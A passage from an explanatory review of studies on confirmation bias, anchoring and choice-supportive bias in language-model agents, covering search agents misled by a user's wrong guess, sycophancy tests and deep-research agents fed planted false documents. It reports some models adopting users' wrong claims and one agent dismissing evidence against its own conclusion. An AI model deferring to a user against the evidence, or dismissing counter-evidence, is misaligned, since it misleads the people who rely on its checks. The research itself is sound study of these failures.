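Across the settings, a higher ratio correlated with more solved games, and the correlation was statistically significant both with and without thinking. Each data point is one model under one prompt, and most models appear several times because Jhaveri and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce the bias. The correlation could arise because more capable models are better at both choosing varied tests and working out rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had the highest success rate and the highest ratio among the thinking models, but it may differ from Qwen3-8B in many other ways.

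Comparing solved and unsolved games within one model avoids some of this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was 0.85 in the games it solved and 0.56 in those it didn't, and QwQ-32B's was 0.66 against 0.31. The two smallest thinking models showed the opposite pattern; Qwen3-8B's ratio, for example, was 0.10 in solved games and 0.15 in unsolved ones. Unsolved games also dominate the overall ratios, because each contributes all 45 tests, while a solved game contributes only those before the correct guess.

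Some models may instead succeed because the hidden rules happen to be ones they would guess anyway. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. The correlation remained, at 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order, so a lucky match with the rules is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the correlation is modest, and this check doesn't control for differences in general ability.

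Changing how a model tests hypotheses gives better evidence of cause and effect. Prompts that told thinking models to consider opposites or pursue two rules at once raised both their ratios and their success rates. These prompts might also have helped the models think of new rules, so the extra incompatible tests may not explain all of the improvement.

### Newer models and a task that requires incompatible tests

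The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones, on a version of Wason's task that uses categories of things instead of numbers. They designed this version partly in response to Klayman and Ha, and criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess relates to the hidden rule.

A game might begin with a bat, a tarsier and a skimmer (a bird). All three are vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". A player that guesses "vertebrates" will never find its mistake by naming more vertebrates. If it tries three insects and learns that they fit, it has to broaden its guess. The player has up to 20 turns, and it learns whether its final answer is right, so it can continue after a wrong one.

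OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the 100 games and its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 41%, the most of any model without extended reasoning. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21% and GPT-5-Nano solved 12%, fewer than any of the models without extended reasoning.

Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were compatible with its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. GPT-5.2-Chat did the opposite of most of Wason's students. This result is a good reason not to describe a preference for compatible tests as a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't prove that newer models have lost that preference, because the game differs from Jhaveri and colleagues' and no model appears in both sets of results.

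Models that made a larger share of compatible tests solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed all 1,200 games individually, allowing for differences between models. The estimated odds of success with only compatible tests were about a sixtieth of those with only incompatible ones. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models. But the game is designed to start players off with guesses that are too narrow, and the most common situation during play was a guess inside the hidden rule, where compatible tests can't refute it. The result shows that many models fail to adapt their testing to this situation, but not that incompatible tests are better elsewhere.

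One possible flaw is that each model also judged, in separate calls, whether its own triples fitted the rule, and sometimes got this wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on success, but they checked only one test and one final answer per game, so they could have missed errors that mattered.

### Finding out what makes a machine turn on

Agents also have to choose their own tests in the blicket task, which developmental psychologists devised to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called "blickets", make a machine turn on. The rule is either "or", where any one blicket is enough, or "and", where all of them are needed at once. Testing the objects one at a time identifies every blicket under an "or" rule. Under an "and" rule with two or more blickets, these tests never turn the machine on, so the agent has to try combinations to learn more.

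Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave this task to language-model agents in 2025. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the agents reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, much like human adults and unlike young children. Failing on "and" rules would resemble confirmation bias if an agent expected an "or" rule and ran only tests that suited one. However, that expectation is a prior belief about which rules are common, and it could be reasonable. An agent might also run the right tests and draw the wrong conclusion.

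*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) examines whether learners do better when they choose their own tests. In earlier studies, adults who failed on "and" rules had only watched evidence that someone else selected. The experiment compared people who chose their own tests with people who watched another participant's, and the results suggest that the earlier failures came from passive watching rather than a fixed limit on what adults can learn. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and they did worse than the best human explorers on "and" rules. Letting an agent choose its evidence is therefore not enough to make that evidence more useful to it.

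Jhaveri and colleagues ran their own blicket games, adding a rule under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. Higher ratios were again associated with more success, but thinking had a less consistent effect than in the number task. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 11% to 32% and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 64% to 57%. Qwen3-32B's ratio with thinking was 0.54, almost four times its ratio in the number task, so the ratio depends on the task as well as the model.

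In these games, a test is compatible if the guess predicts that the machine will turn on. With four objects there are 16 possible combinations, including the empty machine. The guess "object 0 or object 3" predicts "on" for 12 of them, while "object 0 and object 3" predicts "on" for only four. An agent choosing combinations at random would have a ratio of about 0.33 with the first guess and 3 with the second. A preference for "or" rules could therefore lower an agent's ratio even if it had no tendency to seek confirmation.

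## How a starting hypothesis changes what a search agent finds and concludes

In the number and blicket games, the software gives true feedback, so the agent keeps a wrong guess only if it runs unhelpful tests or misreads the results. A search agent faces documents that contradict one another, sees only a few at a time, and decides for itself when to stop looking. Xiao and Yu used the Tannerholt question and 199 others like it to measure how much a user's wrong guess lowers accuracy, and at which step the agent loses the evidence against that guess.

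### One question, four prompts

Xiao and Yu made 1,000 "worlds", each consisting of a question and 19 to 29 documents. A program wrote each world from templates, so the researchers know the right answer and which answer every document supports. Only 200 of the worlds test the effect of a starting hypothesis. The rest belong to two companion experiments, one on the order of search results and one on unproductive earlier work.

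In the Tannerholt world, the agent gets one of four prompts:

- The question alone.
- The question with the user's wrong guess, Maren Corvane.
- The question with a correct guess, in the same words but with Dagny Vantiel's name.
- The question with an instruction to state an initial hypothesis in one sentence before searching.

Because every world appears under every prompt, the researchers can compare the results world by world:

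loss = (1/n) × Σ [C(no guess) − C(wrong guess)]

The sum is over the n worlds with usable answers under both prompts, and C is 1 if the agent's answer is right and 0 if it isn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the faster of the two OpenAI models in the test, the loss was 0.435 over 200 worlds, which means Luna got 87 more worlds right without the guess than with it.

Six of the nine models with usable results lost between 15.2 and 43.5 points of accuracy. The other three, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, had no detectable loss. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than five points in either direction, and Sonnet 5 narrowly missed that standard. The six affected models lost accuracy mostly by giving more wrong answers, while refusals to choose rose by at most 4.6 points.

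A correct guess raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and the gain was statistically reliable in seven models. Luna's accuracy again changed the most, and it was 74 points higher when the user offered the correct name than when the user offered a wrong one. On these figures, users' guesses would improve Luna's accuracy overall if more than about 59% of them were correct. But these users asked the agent to check their guesses, and a check is of little use if it mostly returns the user's own answer.

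Asking for the model's own hypothesis had a much smaller effect. Changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, for Z.AI's GLM-5, was reliable. This is weak evidence that models are less swayed by their own hypotheses than by a user's, because a model would rarely think of Corvane's name on its own, and a name that appears in no document can't lead a keyword search to the wrong records.

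### Where the agent loses the counter-evidence

The counter-evidence in the Tannerholt world consists of first-hand records that name Vantiel. An agent that starts with the wrong guess can fail to retrieve any of them, retrieve one without opening it, or open one and still give the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model retrieved and opened at least one such record, first without a guess and then with the wrong one.

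| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence (%) | Opened counter-evidence (%) | Main failure point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | Not retrieved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | Not retrieved |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | Retrieved but not opened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | Opened, answer still wrong |
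| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | Opened, answer still wrong |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | Opened, answer still wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | None |
| Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | None |
| Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | None |

Luna and Sol missed the evidence at the search stage. The guess raised the share of queries containing the wrong candidate's name from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Because the search tool matches keywords, a query that includes Corvane's name can fill all three places on the results page with records that name Corvane.

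This mechanical effect explains why a page of results is one-sided, but not why the agent answers from that page without searching again. The limit of eight calls allows a second search without the name. Opus 5 also put the wrong name in more of its queries after the guess, 29% instead of 16%, but it lost no accuracy. Luna and Sol opened a first-hand record less often, but when they did, they seldom followed the guess (12% of 41 trials for Luna and none of 66 for Sol). Their errors seem to come mostly from what they searched for and when they stopped.

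A search engine that ranks by meaning might not correct for a misconception in the query. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested rerankers, which reorder search results by how relevant they look, on 2,728 queries that contained a user's misconception. A standard reranker's top ten passages included the correcting evidence as often as the top five from a reranker designed to resist misconceptions. Both rerankers received the same biased queries, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the misconceptions did.

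Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, is the best example of selective reading. When its search results included a first-hand record, it opened one 77% of the time if it had started without a guess, and 39% of the time if it had started with the wrong one. Word matching explains less of this drop, because the records were already in the results and only 15% of the model's queries contained the wrong name. Titles and snippets can reveal which candidate a document supports, so Qwen3-Next may have seen Vantiel's name and still not opened the document, which is a different failure from never finding out that a rival existed.

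Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still found and opened the first-hand records but then followed the guess more often. Among trials in which the agent opened such a record, the share that ended with the wrong candidate rose from 5% to 18% for Haiku 4.5, from 1% to 25% for GLM-5 and from 23% to 45% for MiniMax M2.5. The documents are typically 17 or 18 words long, so these models are very unlikely to have overlooked the right name. They must have given too little weight to the first-hand record compared with the later ones, or too much weight to the user's guess. Real pages are far longer, so an agent reading them could also miss the relevant sentence.

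Xiao and Yu assign an affected model to the first step at which the guess lowers its rate by at least 20 points. A model with no such drop goes into the last category, failing after opening, by default. Multiplying their rates together gives a rough estimate that errors after opening account for about 17 of GLM-5's 21 lost points, but only about 13 of MiniMax M2.5's 21.5 and 10 of Haiku 4.5's 15. Most of the other lost points come from trials in which the agent never opened a first-hand record.

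The tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, can't be included in this comparison because it returned too many empty responses. Only 137 of 200 trials without a guess were usable, compared with 169 with the wrong guess. If it tended to return nothing on questions where it would have hedged, the remaining answers would be unrepresentative. Depending on how the missing trials would have turned out, the wrong guess could have lowered Fable 5's score by up to 17 points or raised it by up to 30.

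### Deferring to the user or updating on a claim

The guess came from a user, so sycophancy could explain the losses. If sycophancy means seeking the user's approval, a model should follow the same claim less when somebody else makes it, or when the user won't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested both predictions on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option to multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly.

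The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than from the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer switched to the source's option more often than to the user's. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, although separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see it.

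These results suggest that Luna may treat a user's guess as information and give it too much weight, without particularly aiming to please the user. They don't establish whether the same thing happened in the search experiment, which didn't vary who made the guess. They also don't predict which models a wrong guess will harm in that experiment. In a further test by Shapira and colleagues, in which half of the suggested answers were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. Yet neither model had a detectable loss when it could search and the user had asked for a check, so a model that often accepts a bare assertion can evidently still check one properly.

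### The order of the search results

An agent can also get its first impression from a page of search results. In Xiao and Yu's second experiment, nobody suggests an answer to the agent. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contains one document that names Ines Ashdown, the right answer, one that names Maren Morrow, and one about something else. The researchers swap only the order of the Ashdown and Morrow documents. The agent has three calls, enough to search once and open both documents.

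Putting the wrong document first made nine models more likely to give the wrong answer, with increases ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. Missing responses left the result for Fable 5 uncertain. Document order affected even the three models that a user's wrong guess hadn't detectably harmed, with increases of 15.0 points for Sonnet 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26.0 for Opus 5.

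The models went wrong in different ways here too. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong candidate in those trials, but did in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong candidate in 66% of them. The effect was smallest for GLM-5, partly because it declined to choose in 89% of trials, which is defensible when the page offers one document on each side. Haiku 4.5 also declined to choose in one logged trial on the Stellenbrook question, where it opened both documents and reported that they conflicted.

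The order effect almost vanished when the researchers removed the search and put all the evidence in the prompt. Only Qwen3-Next still showed one, of 7.5 points. This doesn't establish that searching causes the effect, because the two versions differ in other ways. With everything in the prompt, the model reads five full documents, three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, without using any budget to open them. In the search version, the first page of results is evenly split and the budget is tight. An agent may also have learned that search engines usually put better results first, which makes rank a reasonable tie-breaker on the web, though it carried no information in this test.

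Agents with more time may be less sensitive to rank. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a report, using two open-source agent designs and three language models. They planted credible-looking documents with false conclusions among the agents' web results. The false conclusion was adopted in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents were at the top of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. These agents could read much more of each page than three calls allow, and a planted document didn't have to compete for first place with one that supported the right answer.

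Timing made a much larger difference. The false conclusion ended up in 40.5% of reports when the agent saw it before starting its research, 44.2% when it saw it midway through, and 85.5% when it saw it just before writing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early impressions simply stuck. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent chances to challenge or displace what it read early on. Still, it is a serious problem that two in five reports adopted a false conclusion the agent had seen before doing all of its research.

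### Work that leads nowhere

A starting direction can mislead an agent even if nobody has stated a hypothesis. In Xiao and Yu's third experiment, the agent takes over partway through a search for the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. One trail of four documents leads from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, then to her biography and the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads through the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but never reaches the answer.

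The researchers write up to ten steps along the useless trail into the agent's history, as if it had already made those searches. They then give it 12 calls of its own. They count the agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returns mostly documents from the productive trail. In a second version, they replace the useless trail with ten searches for irrelevant documents, of about the same length, because a long transcript might distract the agent whatever it contains.

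Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with an irrelevant history, and 23.5% with a history of pursuing a dead end. So the length of the transcript accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. Two steps toward the dead end were enough to produce a large drop. The effect was much smaller in seven other models, at 3.6 to 17.4 points, and absent in MiniMax M2.5. Fable 5 wasn't tested because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

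Xiao and Yu present this as a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stay with a failing course because of what you have already invested in it. If the agents were protecting their own effort, they should have persisted less with someone else's. In a separate comparison, the researchers described identical notes as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference in any model. If anything, Qwen3-Next was less likely to change strategy when the notes were described as another assistant's.

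A simpler explanation may account for at least part of the effect. The history ends with a user message telling the agent to continue from where it left off. A model that takes this literally will keep looking into Ilsa Kalvane, whereas a history of irrelevant searches gives it no obvious direction to continue in. Under either explanation, an agent that resumes an unfinished task can adopt the direction of the earlier work along with its findings.

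### Search agents on real documents

In tiny fictional worlds, researchers can trace an error to a step, but they can't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors on the open web in *Lost in the Maze*, running OpenAI's o3 in four agent designs on 300 hard questions that require long searches. They recorded confirmation bias when at least half of an agent's queries pursued a wrong candidate, which happened in 6.7% to 9.7% of runs.

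In one example, the answer was the birth name of the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma. The agent took an early hint to mean a Filipina actress, and its 49th query was still about actresses and the Philippines. Spending half of a search on a wrong lead isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because the lead may have been the best one available, and there was no run without the early hint for comparison. The two designs with the largest tool budgets more often came across the right answer but failed to use it, in 26.0% and 30.7% of runs.

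Other studies of research agents use similar labels. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) attributes some of the failures of six agents to an anchoring effect, on tasks selected to expose errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more specific case, in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro concluded that it had refuted a hypothesis because no model scored above 85% on synthetic data it had made. The agent then wrote that the data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and dismissed it for reasons that didn't address it. An earlier, easier version of the data had produced a score of 100%. This looks very much like biased interpretation, though a single case can't show how common it is.

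In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ranked five competing beliefs about each research task by plausibility and started an agent with either the most or the least plausible one. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and searched the live web. Later evidence overturned 24.0% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. Some increase is unavoidable, because an implausible belief is more likely to be wrong. But the final reports also got worse. On one of the two sets of tasks, they contained 12.9% of the expected findings instead of 17.5%, so the agent didn't fully recover from its poor start.

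The closest counterpart to the Tannerholt test, in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 real documents. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano, 100 questions that require several steps of research. They placed a wrong hint in the conversation before the search began, as a tentative guess by either the user or the model. The hint was usually an answer that the model itself had given when it couldn't search.

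| Agent and hint | Correct answers (%) | Answers naming the wrong candidate (%) | Pages with the answer retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, no hint | 29 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5, wrong hint | 26 | 10 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5, correct hint | 46 | 2 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron, no hint | 13 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron, wrong hint | 19 | 21 | 31.4 |
| Nemotron, correct hint | 34 | 1 | 35.2 |

The wrong hint clearly influenced the answers but didn't consistently lower accuracy. These agents failed on most of the questions anyway, so many of the answers the hint could change were already wrong or missing. A wrong guess does the most damage when the agent would have succeeded without it, which was often the case in the fictional worlds.

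The hint didn't reduce retrieval either, unlike in Luna and Sol. This study's search tool compares the meaning of queries and documents instead of matching keywords, which fits the suspicion that keyword matching caused much of the loss in the fictional worlds. But the models also differ, so this is only weak evidence about the cause.

In a smaller set of runs, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of those runs. Putting the passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a passage that didn't settle the question. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and returned no answer. An agent can therefore fail at a fourth point, after it has the evidence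 and without ever committing to the wrong candidate.

To isolate how models weigh evidence, the researchers also removed the search tool and gave the models passages from real documents that contained the right answer. When the conversation included the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. The accuracy of Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed by two points or less. When the user instead claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b.

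These two models lost accuracy in different ways. Nemotron mostly adopted the user's answer. Of the 67 questions that gpt-oss-120b no longer got right, it declined to answer 34 and agreed with the user on only 19. Some of the refusals may mean only that it couldn't confirm what the user had asked it to confirm, so a drop in accuracy under pressure can overstate how often a model adopts the user's belief.

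## Holding on to an earlier answer, and giving it up under criticism

In Pagadala and colleagues' tests, some models had the right answer available and still gave it up when a user insisted on a wrong one. An agent can also make the opposite mistake by keeping its own wrong answer despite good advice to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both mistakes in the same models. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint, and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

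### Answering the same question twice

The experiment starts with a question that has two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The model chooses one, and the researchers calculate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the two answer letters. They first adjusted this measure on 40,000 other questions so that 80% confidence would mean roughly an 80% chance of being right.

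The model then sees the question again, along with a response presented as coming from another language model. The prompt gives this adviser's accuracy, which ranges from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees or offers no opinion, and the model can keep or change its answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could pair any question with any opinion and accuracy.

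In half the conditions, the model's first answer is still in the transcript when it answers again. In the other half, the researchers replace that answer with "xx".

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy. When its first answer was visible and the adviser had no opinion, Gemma never changed its answer, even though about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed it about 12% of the time.

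Stubbornness explains at most part of this difference. The software picks answers partly at random, so an unsure model will sometimes answer differently the second time, and a visible first answer may prevent that. The effect on confidence is harder to explain this way. A visible answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no information about the city.

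The next table shows how often four models changed their answer when the adviser disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden (%) | First answer visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o is the exception. It changed only 0.7% of visible answers when the adviser had no opinion, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones. Once the adviser disagreed, it made little difference whether the answer was visible or hidden. A fifth model, a 7B chat model from DeepSeek, couldn't use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

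### Comparison with an ideal observer

An accurate adviser ought to change a model's mind, so a rate of 85% isn't necessarily too high. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the models with an ideal observer, which revises its confidence by Bayes' rule. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, the confidence after a disagreement should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

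Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The formula gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. It should change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its mind far too easily. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma changed most answers unless its confidence was above 96%, whereas the ideal observer would keep any answer it held with more than 70% confidence. When the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma's threshold was 92%. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, so that its advice gave no information, Gemma typically changed answers it held with less than 77% confidence.

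On average, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after a disagreement, but rose only 1.10 times as far after an agreement. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The disagreement ratio is a little fragile because the ideal change is zero for an adviser with 50% accuracy, which makes the ratio undefined in that case. But the thresholds support the same conclusion without it.

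Gemma resisted changing answers it could see because seeing them boosted its confidence, an effect the researchers call a choice-supportive bias. After they subtracted that boost, objections still lowered its confidence twice as far as they should have. This is the reverse of confirmation bias, which would make a model discount objections. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences made the models too deferential to objections, but they point out that ordinary sycophancy should also make a model overvalue agreement.

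The two errors can partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed with a visible answer, Gemma 3 12B ended up 0.09 more confident than the ideal observer on average, and Gemma 3 27B was within 0.01 of it, but GPT-4o was 0.25 less confident. An agent's own answers normally stay in its transcript, so a model making two large errors in opposite directions could seem well calibrated in a test that measured only final confidence.

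### Whether it matters whose answer it is

A model might keep a visible answer for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as copying it without considering the question. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma pick the even number out of two, a task it could do perfectly, and in one condition they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it clearly wasn't copying blindly. However, a model that corrects an obvious mistake might still copy an answer it is unsure about, and Gemma was often unsure about the latitudes.

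Another possibility is that anything written in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. The researchers tested this with 400 invented cities, putting all their latitudes in the prompt so that the model did not have to rely on its training. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model persists with an answer because it is the model's own. The result is good evidence against anchoring, since an anchor should work whoever supplied it. But the new prompt also included a sentence saying that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original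 prompt had no such sentence about Gemma's own answers. That sentence may be why showing the other model's answer had no significant effect. Including it in both prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates more of the possible causes. Before the advice, the transcript contains the model's full reasoning and answer, its answer alone, an argument for a wrong option in the model's own voice, or filler of the same length with no answer in it. Some versions quote this earlier material in the user's message instead of presenting it as the model's previous turn. Each version also has a control without the advice, to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

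### How a choice changes later descriptions

A model's choice can also affect how it later describes the options, which matters if another agent or a person relies on the description. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

The first is a memory task that psychologists designed for people. A model makes five choices, each between two options with ten features apiece. Some features are good, such as "very comfortable seats", and others are bad, such as "unidentified rattling sound". Later in the same conversation, the model gets a list of features, some of them new, and has to match them to the options. People make mistakes because they forget, but the original descriptions are still in the text the model receives.

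Most of the 17 models nevertheless tended to attribute good features to the options they had chosen. OpenAI's GPT models did the same with bad features, so they seem to have been naming the chosen option whatever the feature, rather than defending their choice. The other families either resembled people or favoured their choices more strongly than people do, although some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no significant bias. Within a family, larger models generally had less bias.

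The second task does not require recall. One agent chooses between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. An evaluating agent is given the characteristics and the decision, then interprets the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o scores each interpretation from −5 (negative) to 5 (positive). Across 19 models, interpretations of the chosen candidate were mostly positive or close to neutral, while every model's interpretations of the rejected candidate were negative on average. An agent might describe a liking for routine as reliability in the chosen candidate and as inflexibility in the rejected one.

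Zhuang and colleagues assigned the characteristics at random, so neither candidate was better by design, but the agent's choice wasn't random. It may have preferred a candidate partly because it already interpreted that candidate's neutral characteristics favourably. Asking for interpretations before the choice, or making the choice with a coin toss, would help to separate that earlier opinion from any effect of the choice itself. The size of the bias also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding the words "to you" could change it considerably, and it grew when the prompt implied that the agent controlled the decision.

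### Preferences that nobody put in the prompt

A model can also acquire a preference in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for such preferences in investment decisions about 427 large American companies. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each company's shares. The buy arguments all predicted a 5% rise in the price, and the sell arguments a 5% fall. Six other models read balanced sets of these arguments and chose "buy" or "sell" ten times for each company, with the arguments randomly reshuffled each time.

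The preference score for a company is the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten. A model that chose "buy" eight times and "sell" twice would score 0.6. Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the sector, while GPT-4.1 averaged between 0.34 and 0.48. Coin tosses would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences were fairly weak. The score also doesn't show the direction of the preference. A model that answered "buy" every time would get the maximum score without distinguishing between companies.

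Lee and colleagues tested how firmly the models held these preferences. In the sector where each model's preference was strongest, they gave the model more arguments against its preferred decision than for it, such as three against and two for. The models nearly always changed their decision when all the arguments opposed it, but did so much less often when even a minority supported it. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, were particularly resistant to changing.

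Another test kept the number of arguments equal but made the opposing ones predict larger price changes. It used two investing styles, momentum (buying shares that have recently done well) and contrarian (buying those that have done badly). All six models leaned towards the contrarian arguments, though for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral's 24B model the difference could have been due to chance. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% change and the supporting ones only 5%, most models reversed their decision less than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference, reversed most often.

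Lee and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but an unbiased reader with a modest initial preference could behave similarly. Suppose the odds start at 3:1 in favour of buying, and each argument for buying doubles them while each argument against halves them. Equal numbers of arguments for and against leave the odds at 3:1, so the reader buys. Two for and three against lower them to 3:2, and the reader still buys. Three against and none for lower them to 3:8, and the reader sells. This reader gives every argument the same weight but can still seem stubborn when the evidence is mixed.

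The experiment therefore shows that the models' preferences persisted, but not that the models discounted opposing arguments. DeepSeek-V3 became much less certain when most of the arguments opposed its preference, which is some evidence that arguments had an effect even when the decision stayed the same. Either way, a bank that wants recommendations based on its own research should be concerned, because it didn't supply the initial preference.

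### Putting more money into a failed decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of an earlier decision to pursue it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment on people to test OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency. The model plays a finance executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learns how that division performed over five years and splits another $20 million between the two. In a comparison version, a predecessor made the first decision. In the original experiment, people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

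The model did the opposite, giving a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first decision itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Successful divisions received $14.41 million and $14.19 million in the same two cases. The results of the first investment had a very large effect on the size of the second, while responsibility for the first decision had almost none.

In another experiment, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division. But it endorsed moving the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of trials after a failure, compared with 85.8% after a success. Because it supported abandoning successes more readily than failures, it may be avoiding escalation for reasons other than good judgement.

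Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss what to do after a failure. The copies escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one was the decision-maker and the other an assistant. There is an error somewhere in the published results, so the 99.2% figure, which would be alarming, may be wrong. The average shares of the money that went to the consumer products division are reported as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates. The conditions had nearly equal numbers of trials, so these shares would average about 0.73, but the reported average for all trials is 0.487.

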